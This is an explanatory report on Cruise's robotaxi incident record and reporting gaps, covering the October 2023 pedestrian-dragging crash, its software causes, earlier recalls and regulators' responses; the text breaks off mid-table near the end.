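# Cruise's incident record before the October 2023 pedestrian-dragging crash, and whether it gave warning

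## What was Cruise, what happened on 2 October 2023, and who kept the record of earlier incidents?

Cruise was an American company that developed driverless cars and ran them as taxis, chiefly in San Francisco. It started there in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in the city in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. By autumn 2022 it also had permits for Phoenix and was pursuing a service in Austin. These dates come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 automated driving systems (ADS) across the whole company. An ADS is the sensors, computers and software that drive a car without a human.

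Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona could see through a car's cameras and guide it, and contractors in San Francisco went out to recover disabled cars. No one watched each car continuously, and Koopman (2024) stresses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that there was no real-time safety supervisor.

### Who regulated what

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether an automated car could be on the state's roads. It issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver aboard, driverless testing, and deployment, meaning regular service to the public. Cruise held all three in October 2023, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The difference between testing and deployment determined which collisions a company had to describe to the state.

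The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, so it decided whether Cruise could take fares and at what hours. On 10 August 2023 it let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides around the clock. The following week, after two collisions, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, as Axios reported in *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023).

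At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversaw the vehicles as equipment. A company could fit an ADS to a car already certified to federal safety standards, or rely on an exemption, and put it on the road subject to state and local law. NHTSA's main powers, which applied once the car was on the road, were to demand information, investigate suspected defects and require recalls.

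San Francisco could not grant or refuse permits itself. The DMV and the CPUC had overlapping jurisdiction, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), and the city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing more cars. In a filing on the CPUC's draft decision, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, objected that the CPUC cited DMV approvals and implied that the CPUC itself lacked the power to deal with hazards from the cars' current performance. Although the DMV and NHTSA were clearly responsible for collisions, no regulator was as obviously responsible for cars that stopped in a traffic lane without damaging anything.

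### The crash and its aftermath

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. When the light changed, both drove towards the far crosswalk, and a woman then entered it against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. According to Koopman's reconstruction, the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again, because its software had classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.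 She survived with serious injuries.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In those briefings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event and waited for questions. Connection problems disrupted the video in three meetings, and the staff did not bring up the dragging themselves. City fire, police and transport officials saw the video without interruption, noticed the second movement and asked about it. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account of its own meeting, saying that the footage ended at the first stop and that the department learned of the rest from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits because it judged that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented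 safety information. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere.

How deliberate the omission was remains partly in dispute. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced the settlement, a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The evidence about Cruise's statements to the press is clearer. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after impact, hours after senior colleagues knew otherwise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith concludes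 in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. General Motors eventually shut the company down, as Aleksandar Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

### Who recorded the earlier incidents

No public body kept a full account of what Cruise's cars had done before the night of 2 October 2023. The surviving record consists of official reports, fire department paperwork and video. Each of these has its own rule for what was included, or no rule.

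The broadest requirement to report collisions was federal. Since the summer of 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order had required companies running automated vehicles to report any crash in which the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it was over, regardless of which California permit the car was using. A crash meant any physical impact with another road user or with property that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. A car that touched nothing could still be involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to somebody else's impact. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) and *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) share this definition, so the same definition applied to Cruise's reports from 2021 and from 2023.

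The deadlines changed slightly between the two versions. From May 2023, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a person outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It then had to file an update on the tenth day. It had five days to report a crash if the worst result was a towed vehicle or an inflated airbag, and until the middle of the following month to report anything milder.

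A stall is an unplanned stop in a traffic lane from which the car does not promptly recover by itself. Unless it contributed to an impact, it did not count as a crash, however long it lasted or whoever it blocked. NHTSA could still investigate incidents without a crash, but the order gave companies no standing duty to report them, so near misses were left out too. Issues in Science and Technology published a complaint in 2026 that the federal reports omit close calls, system shutdowns and sensor failures. Companies also did not have to report a contact that caused no damage or injury. That gap bears directly on the events of October 2023, because a car could have bumped something without causing harm, misjudged what had happened and driven on, and nobody would have had to report it to NHTSA.

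The filed reports may also be incomplete. NHTSA's form called for a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports on the October crash, and added it only in November, when General Motors urged it to. Some Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had understood the account to cover the collision but nothing after it. In a draft explanation for staff, a Cruise lawyer wrote that merely notifying NHTSA of the crash had been "our usual practice". Cruise had also left it to a paralegal to write the reports and decide whether an incident required one.

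If Cruise read the form that way before October 2023, a car in an earlier incident could have moved after a collision without the movement appearing in the federal file. A mention of such a movement in a narrative is good evidence that it happened, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the car stayed put. The public may not see some narratives at all, because companies could ask NHTSA to treat them as confidential business information.

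California had its own collision form, OL 316, with space for a description of the accident. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, required a manufacturer to file it within ten days of a collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone. The rule covered only cars operating under a testing permit. Cruise's car was running under the deployment permit on 2 October, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file an OL 316 with the DMV for the most serious crash in its history. It did file another state form, which dealt with insurance and had no narrative. Counting OL 316 forms would therefore understate Cruise's collisions, and the undercount would grow as more of its driving moved from testing to regular service. Like the federal form, OL 316 did not cover stalls.

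The CPUC collected quarterly data from companies in its passenger programmes. The gap in reporting on stalls is easiest to document here, because the commission later moved to close it. In May 2023 CPUC (2023) opened a fast-track review of what companies had to report. CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal*, attached to that ruling, would have required companies to report collisions by deployed cars on the model of the DMV's form, which would have filled the gap in the state's collision record. The commission did not finish the review until 7 November 2024, more than a year after the dragging. CPUC (2024) then announced a duty, which it described as new, to report "stoppage events", in which cars get stuck during operations. Companies may have reported something on the subject before, since CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* refers to settling "the level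 of detail" for such reports. Cruise's conduct suggests that they had not reported much, because in January 2024 it offered, as part of a settlement, to start giving the CPUC better data on collisions and on minimal risk conditions. A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a driverless car seeks after a fault or a crash; despite the name, it need not be the safest option.

Later still, California DMV (2025) proposed that manufacturers report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a car stops in an active lane and cannot keep driving. So neither agency had this kind of reporting in place while Cruise's cars were stalling in San Francisco.

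The fire department filled part of the gap by accident. Firefighters began reporting problems with driverless cars on an existing form, the Unusual Occurrence report, which they addressed to the chief of department. In one report, dated 11 March 2023, the crew of Truck 3 described coming upon two Cruise cars on Geary Street while returning from a call. In notes in the same file, officers complained as early as January that the cars were entering emergency scenes or hindering responses (San Francisco Fire Department, 2023). Crews wrote most of the reports after May 2023, and in June the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023). City officials took the problem to the CPUC that summer. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) raised the question of how, and how quickly, companies should clear cars that block emergency crews.

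These forms recorded incidents that the crash reports missed, because fire crews could file one about a car that had hit nothing. But crews filed a form only when a firefighter thought the encounter was worth reporting, so a car that stalled where no fire engine needed to pass went unrecorded. The rise after May is also hard to interpret. It could reflect more cars on the road, more problems per car or crews' greater willingness to report, and is probably some mixture of these. The total includes incidents involving Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's.

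The remaining records came from the press and people with phones. No one was required to film Cruise's cars, and people tended to film on busy streets and when a car did something odd or alarming. Such video still reached regulators. When NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October 2023 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it cited four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, including the dragging. The other two had appeared only on social media, according to Quinn Emanuel, so they were missing from the reporting system that NHTSA had built to find defects. Cruise did not necessarily break the rules, because the order did not count an alarming encounter without contact or damage as a crash. Video of this kind shows what a car did, but not what the software had detected or why the car responded as it did.

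Cruise had the fullest record. Its internal database, RINO (Road Incident Notes and Outcomes), held photographs and videos for every incident, and the company could retrieve detailed logs from the cars. Outsiders have seen little of this material beyond what concerns the October crash. Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators and the press, and excluded the safety of the cars from its scope. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes of the October crash only, and Smith criticises how heavily Cruise blacked out the published version of Exponent's report. Cruise's files may therefore contain earlier cases of a fault that don't appear in the public documents.

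### Three senses of "precursor"

Almost any mishap can look like a warning once something terrible has happened. A precursor is an earlier event that shares an outcome, a mechanism or a general weakness with a later, worse one, and it matters a lot which of these they share.

Two events share an outcome when they result in the same kind of harm, whatever the cause. For example, a driverless van might knock down a cyclist, stop, and then roll onto his leg because a brake has failed. This would share an outcome with the 2 October crash, because in both cases a vehicle injures someone by moving after a collision. Cruise could have learned from such an incident that the moments after a crash are dangerous, but the remedy would have been better brakes, which would not have helped the woman under the car.

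Two incidents share a mechanism when the same technical step goes wrong in both, even if one of them harms nobody. Suppose a car hits an empty plastic dustbin head-on, its software classifies the collision as a side impact, and the car pulls over with the bin scraping along underneath. Nobody is hurt, and there may be no damage worth reporting. Yet an engineer who traced the scraping back to the wrong classification would have found the fault that later led a car to drag a person, and would have had a good chance of fixing it before that happened.

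A shared general weakness is a much looser sense of "precursor". For example, a car might mistake an awning at a street market for a low bridge and stop in the lane for half an hour. Like the car on 2 October, it would have misread an unusual scene and acted on the mistake. But a great many failures of a driverless car fit that description. A long run of them may be a reason to slow down the whole service, but it would not have led anyone to the software that handles collisions. An event can also be a precursor in more than one sense. If the dustbin had been a cyclist, that case would have shared both mechanism and outcome with the October crash.

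The surviving records differ in which of these incidents they would show. An injury from a car that moved after a collision should have led to a federal report, though the report might not have mentioned the movement. Cars behaving wrongly in awkward places are easy to find in firefighters' forms and bystanders' phone recordings. The dustbin incident would most likely have been recorded only in RINO or in the car's own logs.

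## Why did the car move again with a person underneath it?

The car pulled over because its software mistakenly reported a side collision, but several other things also had to go wrong for it to drag the woman 20 feet. The fullest account of them is Exponent's root cause analysis, dated 12 December 2023, which Cruise released as an appendix to Quinn Emanuel's report.

Exponent inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's engineers. Its inquiry was not fully independent, because Cruise commissioned it, supplied the data and had already done its own analysis, which Exponent reviewed. Exponent also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman, who worked from the published reports, advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That caution applies more to Exponent's judgements about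 what was avoidable than to the speeds, times and positions it took from the car's recordings.

### How the software chose a response

The collision detection subsystem registered a possible collision when its sensor readings passed a threshold. It then estimated how likely the collision was to have injured someone, based partly on what the car had hit and partly on where on the car the impact occurred. It sorted what the car had hit into only two groups. Motor vehicles and other large objects went into one, and everything else, including anything the software could not identify, went into the other and was treated as a person outside a vehicle. It classified the location of the impact as the front, rear, left side or right side.

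The estimated severity then determined the post-collision response. In an emergency stop, the car stops and stays there. In an outermost-lane stop, the pull-over manoeuvre used on 2 October, it drives on to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes pulling over as the response "in many cases". Cruise blacked out the tables showing which collisions led to which response, so outsiders can't tell how severe a side impact with a person had to be for the car to stay put.

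A separate set of checks monitored the car for malfunctions and ranked its remaining driving ability on five levels, which Cruise called degraded states. Exponent reproduces their definitions from a 2022 Cruise safety report.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs maintenance | Finishes its shift as normal |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
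| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions, and parks |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane and parks |

The car was in none of these states just before the crash. Technicians had recalibrated its right front camera that morning and confirmed the problem was gone. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman describes it as a case of "functional insufficiencies", meaning that a system can work as designed and still fail to handle a situation.

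### The crash in seconds

The times below, from Exponent, count from the moment the Cruise car first touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact; the car is travelling at 18.4 mph |
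| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering; the car has reached 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops for the first time |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | The traction control system activates as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

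Seven links connect the Nissan's impact to the dragging.

### 1. The software did not anticipate that she might enter the lane

The Cruise car detected the woman 38.3 seconds before hitting her. It correctly identified and tracked her as she crossed Market Street and then entered the far crosswalk, and it was tracking the Nissan too. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan showed that they might collide. But the software used those predictions only to check whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit her, so it did not account for where she might go afterwards. Exponent counts this as a contributing factor.

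Koopman finds fault with the car's driving even earlier. During the 2.6 seconds the woman took to cross its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She was, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Koopman argues that this may have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The case is arguable, because the rule tells drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a vehicle hitting a pedestrian and throwing them into another lane is quite foreseeable.

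Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car had to hit her at all, although both rely on the same calculation. Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the car could have avoided her completely if the software had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. The software took about half a second longer, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it reached her. Exponent concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable", while Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to stop.

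Koopman and Exponent differ little on what the car could have done after she landed. It could have stopped in time only if the software had reacted instantly, and Koopman concedes that readers may think some delay is unavoidable in a real system. Braking slightly sooner would still probably have reduced her injuries. Exponent accepts that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

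Exponent goes further and suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent puts the typical human reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds, so many drivers would have braked too late, but software should react faster. A system designed to brake for a crash in the next lane could probably have avoided her, but Cruise's software braked only for an obstacle in the car's own path.

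### 2. The software lost track of her

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the software was identifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By then it was also registering occupied space ahead of the car and an unidentified object that it could not track accurately. The occupied space triggered the braking. Koopman credits Cruise for treating an unidentified obstacle as a possible person, but argues that the software should not have "forgotten" someone another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

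Her position also made her harder to locate. The subsystem depended on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to locate objects around a collision. Just before impact, the lidar sensors had only one of her legs in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. Koopman attributes this to the car's body, which blocked the sensors' view of the area close to it.

Accounts differ on where the pedestrian was just before the Cruise car hit her. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, a remote assistance operator saw "ped flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on the bonnet. Exponent concluded that she was face down on the road before the impact. Exponent's account is better supported because it is based on the car's video, whereas Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the operator. The operator may also have confused the Cruise car with the Nissan,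 which had carried her on its bonnet and roof. Her position matters for the recall because Cruise described the fault there as one that could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground.

### 3. The software placed the impact on the side

According to Exponent, the car's intermittent failure to identify her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the pull-over or to anything else it did after the collision. The subsystem treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so it would have handled a pedestrian, a dustbin and an unknown shape in the same way.

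The software's critical error was misjudging the pedestrian's position. The subsystem used tracking data from just before the impact to decide which part of the car had been involved. Those data wrongly placed her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact. Labelling her a pedestrian throughout would not have prevented the second movement unless the software had also located her more accurately.

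### 4. The software chose the milder response

The subsystem recorded a side impact, so it selected an outermost-lane stop instead of an emergency stop, even though its rules treated the object as a person. Presumably Cruise's engineers reasoned that someone struck by the side of a car would fall away from it, not under it. But the design depended on locating the impact correctly in the first moments after a crash, when the sensors might have a poor view. Koopman argues that, with the technology at that stage, a car should not move after an injury crash without human input or a very fast response from a remote operator.

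Cruise's first explanation was less clear about who or what had made the choice. Before Cruise met NHTSA the next morning, Matt Wood, its director of systems integrity, proposed explaining the movement as "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". Quinn Emanuel attributes the label "minor collision" to remote assistance. But the car started moving again 1.83 seconds after impact, and an operator who connected to it reported that it was already pulling over, so a label from remote assistance could not have caused the manoeuvre.

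### 5. A map error hid the fact that the car was already in an acceptable place

The car first stopped in the outermost lane, with the Nissan on its left and a bicycle lane behind flexible posts on its right. That position met the location requirement for an outermost-lane stop. But the car's semantic map, which labels features such as lanes and their edges, had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software treated the car as not yet having reached an acceptable stopping place and sent it forward.

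Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. Cruise agreed in its January 2024 statement but said the error was "not a leading cause". That is fair as a description of the general danger, because a car in an inner lane could have pulled over with someone underneath even with a perfect map. On this street, though, Exponent's account implies that a correct map would probably have kept the car where it was, despite the mistake about the side impact. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable, so a system has to be safe when they occur.

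### 6. The car did not wait for remote assistance

The pause between stopping and moving again was far too short for anyone to look at the scene. Koopman notes that the software sent a request to remote assistance but did not wait for an answer. Staff there could not steer the car remotely, and they intervened only when the software sent a request. While a request was pending, the software alone determined whether it was safe enough to continue.

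According to Koopman, remote assistance connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. One operator recalled that it was possible to "see and hear the bumps", though Koopman says the video and audio were apparently slightly delayed. A faster connection would therefore have been of limited help. A rule requiring the car to stay still until someone had checked around and beneath it would have worked even if the operator had taken a minute to answer.

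On 16 October the DMV and the California Highway Patrol asked Cruise whether remote assistance had been connected when the car moved forward, and whether the car had initiated the movement itself. Cruise answered yes to both but said the operators gave no input until after the final stop. It described the pull-over, during which the car dragged the pedestrian, as one minimal risk condition and the stop that ended it as another.

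### 7. The software did not recognise that a person was underneath

From the impact until the car came to rest, the wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. He points out that recognising what this camera showed could have prevented the dragging, even without a sensor beneath the car.

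The car's anti-lock brakes activated when its left front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and its traction control activated two seconds after it set off again. The software did not combine these signals with the recent collision and her disappearance to infer that somebody might be trapped.

The second movement is the clearest case of the car doing worse than a human driver would have. Exponent says an alert driver would have known after the impact that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without investigating. But it thought a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported Exponent as finding that a human would have performed better than the robotaxi, which is true of the second movement but not of the first impact.

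### Why the car stopped after 20 feet

The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. A camera frame from 3.4 seconds after the impact shows the woman's leg around the left rear wheel. Koopman reads a graph of the wheel speeds as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph soon afterwards, although the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. Over the next two seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed more and more from that of the other wheels, until the software treated the difference as a malfunction. The car then entered a degraded state and slowed to a halt, but the software had not detected what caused the difference.

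Exponent describes the result as an "immediate stop", but the car took three more seconds to stop. Koopman argues that it was the gradual stop Cruise specified for the fourth degraded state. The timing supports this, because the car had braked at an average of 0.44 g during its first stop, and at that rate it could have stopped from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds. Recognising that a person was trapped would have been a reason to brake much harder.

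Without the wheel problem, the dragging could have gone on much longer. Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or one full block, according to Quinn Emanuel. At a meeting the next day, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet. The engineering and safety teams asked at the meeting whether to ground the fleet until they could develop a rapid fix to improve the detection of pedestrians, including those underneath a car. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

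### What the recall changed

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, after estimating that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On 2 November it submitted a recall report to NHTSA. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), submitted on the agency's form five days later, describes the defect in the same way.

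Cruise defined the defect as a fault in the collision detection subsystem that could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still. It said this could happen when a car hit someone "positioned low on the ground" in front of it. In the November report, Cruise estimated that all 950 recalled systems had the defect and gave their production dates as 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023. The defect had therefore been in the software for almost two years before the dragging. Cruise cited no earlier case in the report in which the defect had affected a car's behavior, and called the October crash a "singular incident".

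Cruise responded with a software update to the same subsystem, and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. It installed the new version in its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. Cruise did not explain whether the update located impacts more accurately, ruled out pulling over after more kinds of collision, or both. This matters because a better estimate of location could still fail if the person were in some other awkward position, while a rule to stay still after hitting any possible person would not depend on knowing exactly where that person was.

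The recall covered only some of the failures. Cruise's description of the defect left out the map error, the decision to move without waiting for remote assistance and the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. Cruise also did not promise that its cars would be able to detect someone trapped underneath. It may have worked on these problems outside the recall. In January 2024 Cruise said that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues", but it gave no details.

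In its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent on 27 November, NHTSA asked about the subsystem and also about how Cruise's software dealt with fallen pedestrians, objects close to the car but outside a sensor's view, and imminent conflicts between other road users nearby. It asked whether the software and the remote assistance staff could each link a detected collision to the particular person or object involved. For every relevant crash, Cruise had to state whether the car had lost track of whatever it hit and whether it had then pulled over, stopped in its lane or resumed driving.

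NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cited the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business, with no version of its driving system left on public roads. The agency did not publish findings on the wider capabilities it had asked about.

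## What did Cruise's earlier collisions show, and did its cars move after them?

Cruise recalled its software twice before October 2023, each time because of a single collision with another vehicle. The recall reports explain in some detail how the software's decisions led to each crash, but they give only the company's side. A third recall, for unexpected braking, came in August 2024 but covered software that had been on the road since June 2021. In all three cases Cruise had already updated the software when it filed the recall, so the filings made the faults public without changing the cars.

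| Recall | Collisions behind it | Systems covered | Software dates | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22E-072, August 2022 | An oncoming car hit a Cruise car during a left turn | 80 | 13 May to 5 July 2022 | Update on 6 July 2022 |
| 23E-029, April 2023 | A Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus | 300 | 12 January to 25 March 2023 | Update on 25 March 2023 |
| 24E-067, August 2024 | Ten crashes involving hard braking | 1,194 | 1 June 2021 to 14 May 2024 | Updates during 2023 and while the fleet was off the road |

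### The left-turn crash of June 2022

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise said its software predicted that the other driver would turn right, as the lane required, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision.

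McFarland (2022) wrote in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* that the Cruise car stopped in the intersection. The other driver then left the turning lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise car near its right rear corner. McFarland reported "major" damage and minor injuries to passengers.

Cruise argued that the software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to end in a serious collision. It also quoted the police report, which named the speeding driver as the "party at most fault". But the recall report says the software may not have predicted the other car's path correctly or reacted enough when that path changed. Cruise also concluded that the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that the car had to choose between two risks.

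Cruise quickly stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns and confined the cars to a smaller area. It brought the turns back gradually after the July update. The faulty release had been in use for only three weeks when the crash happened.

Cruise stressed that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. But very few of those turns can have involved a car speeding towards the intersection in the wrong lane, and the recall report does not include a count. The total is therefore weak evidence of how well the software handled the situation that caused the crash.

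Cruise submitted the official recall form on 29 August, twelve weeks after the crash. It had met NHTSA several times to explain what happened, and the agency suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public. Cruise called the filing voluntary. McFarland described it as the first recall by any robotaxi operator.

### The bus crash of March 2023

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle. The bus had been pulling out of a stop in front of the car, and at first the software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. Cruise said the software kept estimating the front section's movement and wrongly calculated that it was still moving forward with the traffic.

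The software also assumed that the rear section would follow the front. When the bus slowed down, the software therefore still predicted that it would move away, and the car began braking too late. The rear section, which the car was about to hit, was in view throughout. Although that section was slowing, the software relied on a prediction about the front section, which was out of view.

Cruise had introduced this fault in a software release on 12 January. It said a collision required three things: the software had to detect both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so none of these steps was unusual on its own, but Cruise said the fault had caused no other collisions. It updated every affected car two days after the crash and filed the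 recall form on 3 April.

The fix had therefore been in place long before October. The car that dragged the pedestrian had no unrepaired recalls, according to Exponent's *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023).

Cruise cars had more collisions with large vehicles in August 2023. On 7 August, a driverless Cruise car and the trailer of a turning truck collided near Golden Gate Park, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With Turning Semi-Truck In San Francisco*. Ten days later, a fire engine hit a Cruise car and injured the car's passenger, according to The Washington Times (2023).

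### Hard braking

In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-014, into whether Cruise's cars braked too hard or became stuck in the road. The braking inquiry began with three reports of rear-end collisions. In each, a Cruise car had braked hard as another road user came up quickly from behind. Cruise noted in its later recall report that all three cars had safety drivers aboard.

Cruise gave three possible causes for this kind of braking. The software could wrongly predict where someone close behind was about to go. The car's sensors could become less precise when someone was very near. Or the car could react mistakenly to an apparent danger ahead, unrelated to the person behind.

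The investigation gathered 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA selected them by measures such as how sharply the car slowed, without assessing whether the braking was appropriate, so the total is not a count of mistakes. Cruise's cars contributed to ten reported crashes, which is a more telling figure. Four of these crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or motorcycles.

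Cruise told NHTSA in February 2024 that its cars very rarely braked unexpectedly, and did so much less often than human drivers. It also presented data showing that software updates had reduced such braking. NHTSA asked for a recall anyway as a condition of closing the investigation, and Cruise filed one covering its entire US fleet.

The ten crashes behind the 2024 recall appear to predate the October 2023 dragging. NHTSA's closing summary lists the crash reports by number, and every number is lower than that of the report on the dragging. If the agency numbered reports in the order it received them, all ten reached it before that night.

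### Contacts with pedestrians

NHTSA opened investigation PE23-018 two weeks after the dragging, based on that crash, one earlier reported crash and two videos. It said at the time that the total number of relevant incidents was "unknown".

The earlier crash, which Cruise reported as number 30412-6175, happened on 26 August 2023. A Cruise car waiting at an intersection started to move when the light turned green, and a pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk. The car tried to swerve and stop but hit the pedestrian at 1.4 mph, and the person went to hospital with knee pain, according to *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians* (Laing and Welch, 2023).

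This collision was much milder than the one in October, but both began with a Cruise car setting off on a green light and a pedestrian entering the crosswalk. In August the pedestrian stepped directly into the car's path, whereas the October pedestrian had already crossed the car's lane when the Nissan threw her back.

The two videos showed encounters with no reported collision. In one, a Cruise car accelerates into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reported that the person who posted it said the car had illegally gone through a stop sign and "nearly ran over two moms and their kids". Bensinger (2023) writes that in both incidents the cars appeared not to yield to pedestrians.

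More encounters like these may well have gone unreported, because NHTSA's online complaint form required the car's identification number, which a pedestrian has no way of seeing. Julia Friedlander, who managed policy on automated driving at San Francisco's transport agency, pointed this out to colleagues after a meeting with NHTSA. The only other obvious option was a telephone hotline, which she thought few people would use.

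Even after the dragging, officials in the city where Cruise ran most of its service also had no clear account of the August collision, which had injured a pedestrian. According to 404 Media, NHTSA had redacted the report on the collision before releasing it, and city officials did not know the specifics at the time of that meeting.

In its 27 November letter to Cruise, NHTSA cited a third crash report, numbered 30412-5831, and one complaint from the public. It had also learned of "multiple other same or similar incidents" from local authorities, the press and other sources. NHTSA didn't describe the third crash in the letter, but judging by the report's number, Cruise seems to have filed it before the report on the August collision.

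When NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, it published the following counts.

| What NHTSA counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from Cruise on avoiding pedestrians or on the software's behaviour after collisions | 2,759 |
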